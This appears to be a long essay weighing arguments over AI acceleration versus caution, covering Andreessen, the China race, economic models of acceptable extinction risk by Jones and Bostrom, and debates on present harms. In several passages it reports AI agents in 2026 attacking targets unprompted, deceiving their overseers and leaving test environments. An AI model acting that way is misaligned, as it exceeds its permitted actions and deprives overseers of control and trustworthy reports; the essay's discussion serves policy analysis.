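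Andreessen also doubts that officials can know what to regulate. In the manifesto, he borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that knowledge is scattered among the people closest to a problem and never reaches a central planner intact. The 2023 open letter illustrates the difficulty. It set its limit at the level of GPT-4, which ordinary chatbots passed long ago without a catastrophe. A permanent limit there would have blocked many useful products. Andreessen would rather rely on existing law, since hacking, theft and making biological weapons are already crimes, and use AI to strengthen defences against them.

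However, existing law deters people, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 went after targets that nobody had told them to attack. Andreessen had assumed in 2023 that people would control AI like any other machine. Prosecutors can punish a criminal who uses a model to break into a company, but it is much less clear whom they should punish when a model breaks into one during a test without being told to.

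Lawmakers can also protect start-ups by exempting them. A rule that applies only to developers who spend, say, $500 million on training a model would not affect a company with 20 employees, which could not afford the computing power to train a frontier model anyway. Governments can also begin by requiring companies to report incidents and admit inspectors, instead of choosing technical standards in advance. This would give officials some of the knowledge that Hayek said they lacked.

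The story of the bootleggers also doesn't fit the whole industry. If it did, large companies would ask for strict rules, but Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI's president have all favoured light ones. The story fits Anthropic better, since Anthropic is one of the leading developers and has supported rules for frontier developers. Andreessen also says little about his own interests. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, complains that Andreessen condemns the motives of people paid to study AI's dangers without examining his own, although he will become much richer if AI succeeds.

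Andreessen says that attacking motives is not enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits. Useful evidence would come from how competition changes after a law takes effect. If developers just below the law's threshold stop growing to avoid crossing it, or new companies stop entering the market even though computing costs have not risen, he is right about the harm. If the same few companies dominate in places with and without such a law, the cost of computing is the more likely cause of their dominance.

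### A rival will build it anyway

Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. He argues that China's Communist Party sees AI as a tool for controlling its population and intends to export that system through its loans, telephone networks and apps. He proposes Ronald Reagan's approach to the Soviet Union, "We win, they lose." Vance made much the same case in Paris in 2025. Trump added in September 2026 that winning would help deal with the risks, according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

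The strongest form of their reasoning holds whether or not one dislikes China. Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to slow down without knowing what the other will do. If China slows down, the United States can extend its lead by continuing, and if China continues, the United States has to continue too or fall behind. Continuing is therefore better for the United States in both cases, and Chinese leaders can reason in the same way. Both governments might prefer that both countries slow down, but neither can bring that about alone.

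In June, David Sacks estimated that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China in AI, and said that too much regulation could make it lose that lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). At the end of 2026, the best openly available Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, which is consistent with his estimate but too vague to confirm it. American companies also have unreleased models much stronger than their public ones, so comparing public models may understate their lead, though Chinese companies may have stronger unreleased models too.

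His figure matters because each month that American companies delay shortens their lead by a month if China keeps its pace. Amodei hoped for a year or two more to study current models. If Sacks is right, the United States could not slow down alone for even one year without falling behind. That is a serious objection to a long one-sided slowdown. It would be weaker if Chinese progress depended on copying American models, because then an American slowdown would slow China too. Tighter controls on chip exports could also slow China.

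The reasoning also assumes that the country that builds the most powerful AI will control it. If nobody can control it, building it first wins nothing, and each country would have a selfish reason to stop if it could be sure the other had stopped. The problem would then be trust and inspection, on which the two governments have some common ground. Garekar notes that China is pursuing its own governance of AI, though she thinks global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before the two presidents met, advised against either counting on an agreement or ruling one out. Andreessen's goal of American dominance "including ultimately inside China itself" would make an agreement harder to reach, since no Chinese government could accept that goal.

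Better measurements of the lead would show how long the United States could wait alone without falling behind. But whether it needs to act alone depends on whether inspectors could detect a secret training run in either country, which is a question for engineers and intelligence agencies more than for philosophers.

### The danger is speculative, or AI will spread slowly

Some people reject the warnings because they see no way to test them. Andreessen asks what would falsify the belief that AI will kill everyone, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. He thinks the belief confuses machines with living things. He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own, with no more wishes than a toaster. Jacobs replies that Andreessen is inconsistent, since his essay also promises AI tutors with infinite compassion.

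Andreessen was right to ask for tests, and some of the warnings can now be tested. Amodei gave a date for his botnet forecast, and researchers can measure whether models deceive their overseers or leave their test environments, as several did in 2026. Those models didn't need animal-like desires to do so, which makes the comparison with a toaster less reassuring. But nobody can directly test the claim about extinction.

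Narayanan and Kapoor make a more careful case. They compare AI to electricity and expect the transformation to take decades. A laboratory can invent something long before companies turn it into reliable products, and most organisations take longer still to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories around them. If AI follows the same course, they argue, governments will have time to notice and correct problems, and should spend more on making society resilient than on trying to prevent a sudden disaster.

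Economic history gives this view some support. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, points out that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2 percent a year, despite enormous changes in technology. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* suggests one reason. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive, because other parts of their work, which Jones calls "weak links", have not sped up. He still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will accelerate growth.

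The slow-spread argument is weaker for dangers that don't depend on customers adopting AI. A hospital has to buy an AI system, train its staff and change its procedures before patients benefit. An agent can break into other people's computers without any of those steps, as the incidents of 2026 showed. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore much more convincing about jobs and growth than about cyber-attacks.

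*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82 percent of 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, compared with 37 percent of pairs about jobs. The opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. On existential risk, they disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what would cause what. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, but the finding suggests that a better description of today's models will not end the dispute.

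Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled, agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues trace their dispute to different views of how quickly AI's abilities will grow and whether people can recover from its failures. LeCun expects defences to improve along with attacks, as spam filters did. Yampolskiy replies that people would get no second attempt after an existential disaster. So far every failure has been recoverable, which favours LeCun. The evidence would favour Yampolskiy if a model did damage that its developers could not stop or repair, or if models improved faster than people could find their faults.

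The slow-spread argument also fits badly with the argument about China. If AI spreads like electricity, a lead of six to nine months should matter little, because both countries will spend decades learning to use it. LeCun also expects nobody to gain a lasting advantage, but because breakthroughs will spread so quickly through the industry. Winning the AI race could decide everything only if AI were unusually powerful and its effects unusually sudden, which would make the warnings about it harder to dismiss. Politicians who call superintelligence a fantasy but the race decisive need to explain why a modest technology would give one country lasting dominance.

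### The cosmic argument

Trump, Vance and Sacks, like most politicians who favour building faster, appeal to investment, innovation and rivalry with China. None of these arguments depends on the physics behind effective accelerationism.

The doctrine begins with the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a supply of energy can rearrange itself in ways that capture and use up more of it. From this, beff concludes that the universe favours futures in which matter captures ever more usable energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. Life does this by reproducing, and intelligence does it better by finding new sources of energy. In beff's account, companies and states are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because it directs resources to the organisms that use them best. People should therefore, beff argues, follow the "will of the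 universe" and help this process along.

Beff expects intelligence to leave biology behind, so preserving the human form is not a particular priority of the doctrine. In the manifesto, by contrast, Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and hopes for 50 billion people or more. Self-described accelerationists can therefore disagree about whether humanity's survival matters.

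Even if the physics were right, the moral conclusion would not follow. A contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc* makes the standard objection that something is not good just because the universe tends towards it. One reader of beff's post imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients ought to return to the soil. According to the contributor, supporters respond that resistance is pointless. But if the outcome is inevitable, nobody needs a movement to bring it about.

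The physics is weak as well. Stars produce enormous amounts of entropy without any intelligence, so a tendency towards entropy gives no special reason to expect intelligence. The post's complaint that regulation suppresses variety relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links how quickly natural selection improves a population to how much its members vary in fitness. That is a reasonable argument for letting many start-ups try different things, because when one fails the others survive. But selection works by letting the less fit die out, and there is only one civilisation, so the theorem is a poor argument for risking civilisation as a whole.

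## How much risk would faster progress be worth?

A government has to weigh the benefits of faster progress against the dangers, while supporters of speed and of caution each emphasize one side. Economists can study smaller versions of this choice by using the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs to work out how much money makes up for a small chance of death. The Stanford economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used such figures to ask how great a risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth.

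### Forty years of AI, or none

In Jones's simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and each year carries a probability d of extinction. Society then stops, and the survivors keep the living standard they have reached. The best T is the point at which one more year would cost as much as it gains:

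d × u(c) = g × c × u′(c)

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, with death counted as zero, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more dollar. The left side is the expected loss from risking everyone's life for another year, and the right side is the gain from another year's growth. Dividing both sides by d × c × u′(c) gives the simpler rule that society should continue until a year of life is worth g/d times a year's consumption.

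American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or about $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is now worth roughly six years' consumption. If g is 10 percent and d is 1 percent, g/d is ten, so people should use the AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives, which economists call the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility (a curvature of 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life then reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10 percent growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 33 percent.

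With a curvature of 2, extra money loses its value much faster as people get richer. If c is consumption relative to today's, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and a year of life is worth 7c − 1 times a year's consumption. That multiple reaches ten when people are only 57 percent richer than today, which takes about 4.5 years and carries a total risk of about 4 percent.

The answers differ so much because a curvature of 2 puts a ceiling on wellbeing. Wellbeing is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth, so a person who dies loses six times as much as a survivor could ever gain. Logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, has no ceiling, so a large enough fortune can justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that implication unappealing, and many economists assume a curvature above 1.

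The result is also very sensitive to d. If the risk is 2 percent a year, society should never switch the AI on, because g/d is only five and a year of life is already worth more than that. The break-even risk is about 1.7 percent a year. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and the assumed growth of 10 percent would be five times the American average. If AI added only half a percentage point a year, the top of Cowen's guess, the same rule would mean not switching it on at any annual risk above one in 1,200. People who expect AI to spread slowly should therefore tolerate less risk than people who expect explosive growth, although most of the first group also think the risk is tiny.

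Jones adds that people would disagree about how much risk to accept even if they accepted the same forecasts. A poor person gains much more from extra consumption than a rich person does, and so has more reason to take the risk.

### What longer lives would change

In Jones's second model, society takes a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. Without the AI, growth is an ordinary 2 percent a year and life expectancy is 100. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

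| What the AI brings | Curvature 1.01 | Curvature 2 | Curvature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and 200-year lives | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite wealth at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite wealth and 200-year lives | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

At a curvature of 2, infinite wealth would justify barely more risk than 10 percent growth, but doubling lifespans raises the acceptable risk about sixfold. By the same formula, doubling lifespans with no extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 percent. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer, and it directly offsets the years that extinction would take away. Andreessen's argument about medicine is therefore a much better reason to accept danger than his argument about growth, provided that AI would double lifespans and nothing safer could.

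In the case of infinite wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same. If lifespans double, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too. This increase depends on births continuing at the same rate, so that the population becomes larger. Jones offers a simpler example with a fixed number of births, in which doubling lifespans doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50 percent. On a planet that could support only so many people, however, longer lives would mean fewer births. The total number of years lived would stay the same, and this reason for accepting the risk would disappear.

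Jones acknowledges that he leaves out the possibility of waiting until the AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include ordinary growth and pauses for safety research. Ordinary growth weakens the case for taking risks because people would get richer anyway. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in his code, and the new results included worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

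### Paying for safety

Jones returned to the subject in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). According to DT Next, he at first thought the question was too open-ended for standard economics. He then used the pandemic as a precedent, calculating in an early draft that the United States had in effect spent about 4 percent of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

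If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that amount could justify spending 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones's full model allows for the possibility that the money achieves little, but in most of his scenarios spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is still justified, even without counting future generations. For the United States, 1 percent is roughly $300 billion, several times the annual cost of the precautions that Shulman and Thornley propose and about 300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

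These figures estimate what safety would be worth, but nobody knows how much safety money can buy. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario* reports that Jones's optimal spending is 5.9 percent of GDP when the measures cut the risk by a fifth, and 29.5 percent in a case that also values later generations. If extra research did nothing, the right amount would be zero, however great the danger. A government could reasonably start well below 1 percent and spend more as it learned what worked. Jones's estimate is a strong reason to think that current spending is too low, but it gives little guidance on how high spending should go.

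### Can faster growth lower the total risk?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that standing still is risky, because the world already has nuclear weapons and other dangerous technologies. Many models of this kind leave out this risk. Suppose people face a 0.2 percent risk of catastrophe every year until they invent good defences, which are 50 years away. The total risk is about 10 percent. If they advance twice as fast, they spend only 25 years in danger, and the total falls to about 5 percent.

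Growth can also make people more willing to give up income for safety. People in a poor society may accept a dangerous technology because they badly need the income. As they get richer, extra income matters less to them and they have more to lose. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect that under good policy the risk could rise at first and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have done. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

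The exception is danger that comes from inventing itself. The blog post *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage explaining that faster growth raises this kind of risk if the annual danger grows faster than the rate of experimentation. If people run experiments twice as fast and the annual danger doubles, the total risk is unchanged, because they finish in half the time. But if the annual danger quadruples, perhaps because they have no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next, the total doubles. Amodei's worry about recursive self-improvement is of this kind.

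Toby Ord's estimates give a rough idea of which effect is larger for AI. He attributes 10 percentage points of the risk over the next hundred years to AI, which leaves about 7 points for everything else. Even if advanced AI ended all those other dangers the day it arrived, delaying it by ten years would add only about 0.7 points of risk. On his figures, a ten-year pause would make extinction less likely if it reduced the danger from AI from 10 percent to below about 9.3 percent. Someone who thinks AI is much safer than Ord does, or nuclear war much more likely to end civilisation, could reach the opposite conclusion.

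A contributor to *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a discussion of Aschenbrenner's earlier work, suggests that the argument for speed fails if the danger peaks high enough. If people will almost certainly die during the most dangerous stage however quickly they go through it, they are better off delaying it. The argument about wealth also assumes that somebody acts for society as a whole. The largest technology companies are already rich, yet they invest far more in capability than anyone spends on safety.

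### Why a more powerful technology might spread more slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study harms that fall short of extinction. In their model, a new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. Sectors can adopt it at different times. The best policy is to adopt it gradually at first and then, typically, faster.

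Surprisingly, they find that faster improvement is a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. For example, a bank might hand its payments to an AI and be unable to go back easily. If the AI soon becomes ten times as productive, the bank gains more from it, but a failure also does ten times as much damage. Finding out whether the system is dangerous before committing to it therefore becomes more valuable. A company that doesn't pay for all the damage will tend to ignore this and adopt too soon. One rule for every sector would help but would generally not be enough to correct the problem.

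Gans (2024) replies that the conclusion depends on how regulators learn. If they discover harms mainly by watching people use AI, they learn little by waiting, and wider use will reveal problems sooner. His case is stronger if people can stop using the technology when something goes wrong. A school can drop a chatbot that gives bad advice, so Gans is probably right about most ordinary products. Researchers also learned a great deal from the attack on Hugging Face, which did little harm. But nobody could learn from an extinction, and a company may find it very hard to remove an AI from a power grid that relies on it.

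### Counting only people now alive

Nick Bostrom once calculated that one percentage point of existential risk could outweigh ten million years of delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, February 2026), he makes a very different calculation that considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

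Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then gives people longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. This is the break-even point, not a risk he recommends taking. The break-even point would fall to 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives.

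His more useful models allow people to wait while researchers make the technology safer. Each year of delay lowers the chance of disaster but also means that some people die before they can benefit. The best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should not wait at all. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results:

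| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is not worthwhile if research barely reduces the risk, and a long wait is unnecessary if research reduces it quickly. People who care less about the far future should generally wait longer, because they place less value on centuries of extra life. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, discounting future years at 3 percent increases the best wait from zero to 29 years.

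Bostrom suspects that research will go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei gave a similar reason for not supporting a pause in 2023. But this approach depends on developers being able to keep such a system safely while they study it. Most of the incidents of 2026 began during tests, so that now looks much less certain than it did when Bostrom published the paper.

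The formula also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom sets the annual death rate at 2.5 percent, which gives the right average lifespan but has too many people dying early. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75 percent of the world's population each year. With that rate and the rest of the model unchanged, the best wait for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year is about 11 years, instead of the eight months in Bostrom's table. The best wait is probably closer to ten years, since the death rate would rise as the people now alive grew older.

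### What the critics said

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but here a few developers would be choosing for everyone. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. This is a strong objection to letting a company act on Bostrom's calculation, but it does not show that a voter who wants a long life would be wrong to consent.

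Häggström also doubts that people value long lives as the model assumes. He expects that most would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom allows for people who value extra years less the more they have, and finds that this lengthens the best wait without changing the general pattern. But many people also want their grandchildren to be born and humanity to continue. Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, complains in the discussion below *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the calculation leaves out such wishes, although existing people have them.

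Another commenter argues that if earlier generations had followed the same reasoning, each would have gambled everything on even an extremely slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago, or at least grown far more slowly. Bostrom replied that he considers the narrow view one element of a more plausible view, not a complete guide. He thinks it is closer to how governments behave than equal concern for all possible future people is. Governments do spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, but few politicians would be indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive died happy.

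Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, including secret military projects, development by less scrupulous countries, and a temporary measure that becomes permanent. He considers it relatively safe for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends when a rival catches up, but this also means the pause may be very short.

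### Which inputs could anyone measure?

The answer depends most on whose lives count, which no experiment can decide. If we count only people now alive, and launching AI carries a 10 percent risk, a one-year delay is worthwhile only if it lowers that risk by at least about 0.6 percentage points, or one in 165. In Bostrom's older calculation, which counts everyone who might ever live, a reduction of one in a billion is enough.

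Economists can estimate curvature from people's choices about insurance, work and savings, but only at the incomes people actually have, and no society has ever been 55 times as rich as today's United States. The benefits of AI will be easier to check. Growth appears in national statistics within a few years, and trials could show whether a treatment slows ageing. Because lifespan matters so much in both Jones's and Bostrom's models, good evidence about ageing would help more in deciding how much risk is worthwhile than another growth forecast would.

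There is no track record from which to calculate the chance of extinction. Researchers have a better chance of measuring how quickly safety work reduces dangerous behaviour, but for now they mostly assume a rate. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, supposes that a 12-month pause would lower it to 40 percent, and calculates from those figures how productive the research must be. Changing the assumed effect of the pause moves the estimated risk under one funding plan from 43 to 58 percent.

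The benefit of each month of a pause also depends on how much of the work done during it goes to safety, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI's long-term safety team struggled to get the computing power it needed, and a pause in which safety work faced the same shortage might achieve very little. In one of the paper's scenarios, keeping the monthly risk below a fixed ceiling would take an initial pause of 35.5 months, almost three times the leading developer's 12-month lead.

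Outside evaluators could begin to replace these assumptions by recording how often successive models deceive their overseers or leave their test environments, and how much another six months of research reduces that rate. They would still have to judge what a lower rate implies about extinction. Bostrom expects safety tests to separate clearly terrible systems from ones that are not obviously terrible, but not to distinguish reliably between a 10 percent risk and a 20 percent one. At the actual death rate, and if research lowers the risk by a tenth each year, the difference between those two risks changes the best waiting time by more than six years.

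## Do warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Most calculations of acceptable risk weigh extinction against faster growth and longer lives. They leave out people who lose a job to AI or are denied a loan by a biased algorithm. Critics who put present harms first think politicians and journalists also overlook these people, and that warnings of catastrophe encourage them to do so.

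### The charge

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the broadest version of this complaint. They use the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they treat as one bundle of overlapping beliefs. They argue that the drive to build AGI grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, and that racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people persist in the movement behind it. In their view, its members talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid answering for systems that harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can make safe, instead of trying to build an all-knowing machine.

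Torres explains the link to eugenics in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a public discussion. Early eugenicists tried to control who had children. Some of them later asked why people should stop at improving humanity when they might transcend it, and genetic engineering eventually offered a way to do this without selective breeding. Torres adds that doomers and accelerationists want much the same future of digital minds spreading through space, and disagree mainly about the odds that AGI kills everyone first. Gebru says she could once ignore the people who worried about superintelligence, but they now influence so much of the field's funding that she feels they are "actually preventing me from doing my job".

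The history is partly right, since both camps came out of the small Extropian circle of the 1990s. But an idea's origin is poor evidence of whether it is true, and someone can fear an attack by AI agents without having heard of transhumanism. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan's reply to the thesis, questions whether the label tells us anything at all. The label tells us little about Microsoft, which had ordinary commercial reasons to invest in OpenAI. Gebru's point about funding doesn't depend on this history and is easier to test.

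AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, objects mainly to longtermists' methods. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks are real. But they worry that if people multiply even a 1 percent chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future generations, the result will outweigh any injustice to people alive today. They also suspect that such calculations favour disasters that are easy to model. Human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave governments unable to cooperate against a later threat, but longtermists give this route to collapse far less attention.

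This objection works well against strong longtermism but less well against people such as Evan Hubinger, whose warning concerned the next ten years. AlgorithmWatch also argues that existential risk is a convenient worry for companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and irrelevant if it doesn't. But it overlooks that a frightened government can act against companies in the meantime, as the US government did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

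Other critics think that talk of godlike machines works as advertising. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk encourages countries to race and lets a few executives dominate the discussion of regulation. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats the claim that it intensifies investment, at the expense of poorer countries. Some safety advocates have said things that support this criticism. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, quotes Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, telling senators that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Russell called that sum "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

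### Did the warnings cause it?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate the complaint as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, and leads executives to dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, companies to steer discussion towards the future, and politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether the warnings caused it, and whether it would really divert attention.

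Investment easily meets the first test, since funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. But the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth than the warnings are, and it could also explain why the warnings increased. The extra money could also pay for work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, and their evidence ends in 2024.

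They also overlook the best evidence for a link between warnings and investment, which predates ChatGPT. Fear of a badly built superintelligence helped Demis Hassabis win Musk's money for DeepMind, and it was one of the reasons people founded OpenAI and Anthropic, so the warnings did help cause investment in those companies. But this doesn't show that the warnings distracted anyone from present harms, because a regulator can investigate a biased hiring tool whether or not OpenAI exists.

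Companies have not consistently steered the debate towards the distant future either. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, was sceptical of futuristic predictions and said current problems deserved full attention. In the Senate hearings that Leach studied, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Such rules tend to fall more on the bank or hospital that uses a model than on the company that trains it. A company can therefore use concern about either present harms or distant risks to argue against rules it dislikes.

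### What the public and the press notice

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested how warnings affect public opinion in three online experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 people in Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

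Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

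One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found no such drop. In the first experiment, the existential headlines made AI seem slightly more capable of causing immediate harm.

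These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about priorities, because participants can rate every danger highly, while a government has to divide a limited budget. The researchers also asked people to rank the risks and to sign a petition, which would be closer to a real choice, but their article focuses on the ratings. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. Hoes was suitably careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

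Warnings of extinction may not even hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They argue that campaigns about extinction had failed to mobilise the public, and that concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Ten months after the paper was published, Jacob Coxon's resignation drew more than 100 million views, so extinction can clearly attract attention now. But the voters who rejected data centres two months after that had more local reasons.

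News coverage has also focused more on nearer harms. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. Half covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception. About 13 percent covered discrimination, and a similar share covered privacy. Only 7.2 percent mentioned existential risks. An AI model sorted the articles, and in a hand-checked sample it put about 15 percent of the harms in a clearly wrong category, so small differences between the figures mean little.

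Environmental damage appeared in 1.9 percent of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk did, so critics are right that this present harm received much less coverage than extinction. But these totals can't show that one subject pushed out the other. Showing that would require tracking coverage over time, as *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) did with 74 Swedish opinion articles. It found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards, even though its sample included the months after the letter calling for a pause, when one would expect the most distraction.

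### Researchers and their funding

Researchers who study catastrophe and researchers who study present harms rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83 percent of co-author links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Chains of at most five co-author links connected only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when they shuffled the labels at random.

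The two fields are separate, but less so than the first figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller classified papers by keywords, and 51 percent of the authors in their network had published work that matched both fields' keyword lists. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. With shuffled field labels, the figure is still 53 percent, so most of that concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general.

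Their collection contains slightly more papers on ethics alone (2,959) than on safety alone (2,874). Neither subject appears to have displaced the other, though two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, which would have raised the share of ethics papers.

The evidence of displacement inside companies is better. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI research at five leading AI companies and six American universities up to March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias. Gebru would predict this pattern. But alignment research also makes chatbots more useful and easier to sell, so a company that was not worried about extinction might have made the same choice.

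AlgorithmWatch points to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. Showing that this money came at the expense of work on present harms would require knowing what the donors would have funded otherwise. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna also fund malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, so with less interest in AI risk they might have bought more bednets. The grants could still harm ethics research without reducing its funding, if they lead young computer scientists to choose AI safety for the money. This is a plausible form of Gebru's complaint, and a survey of doctoral students could test it.

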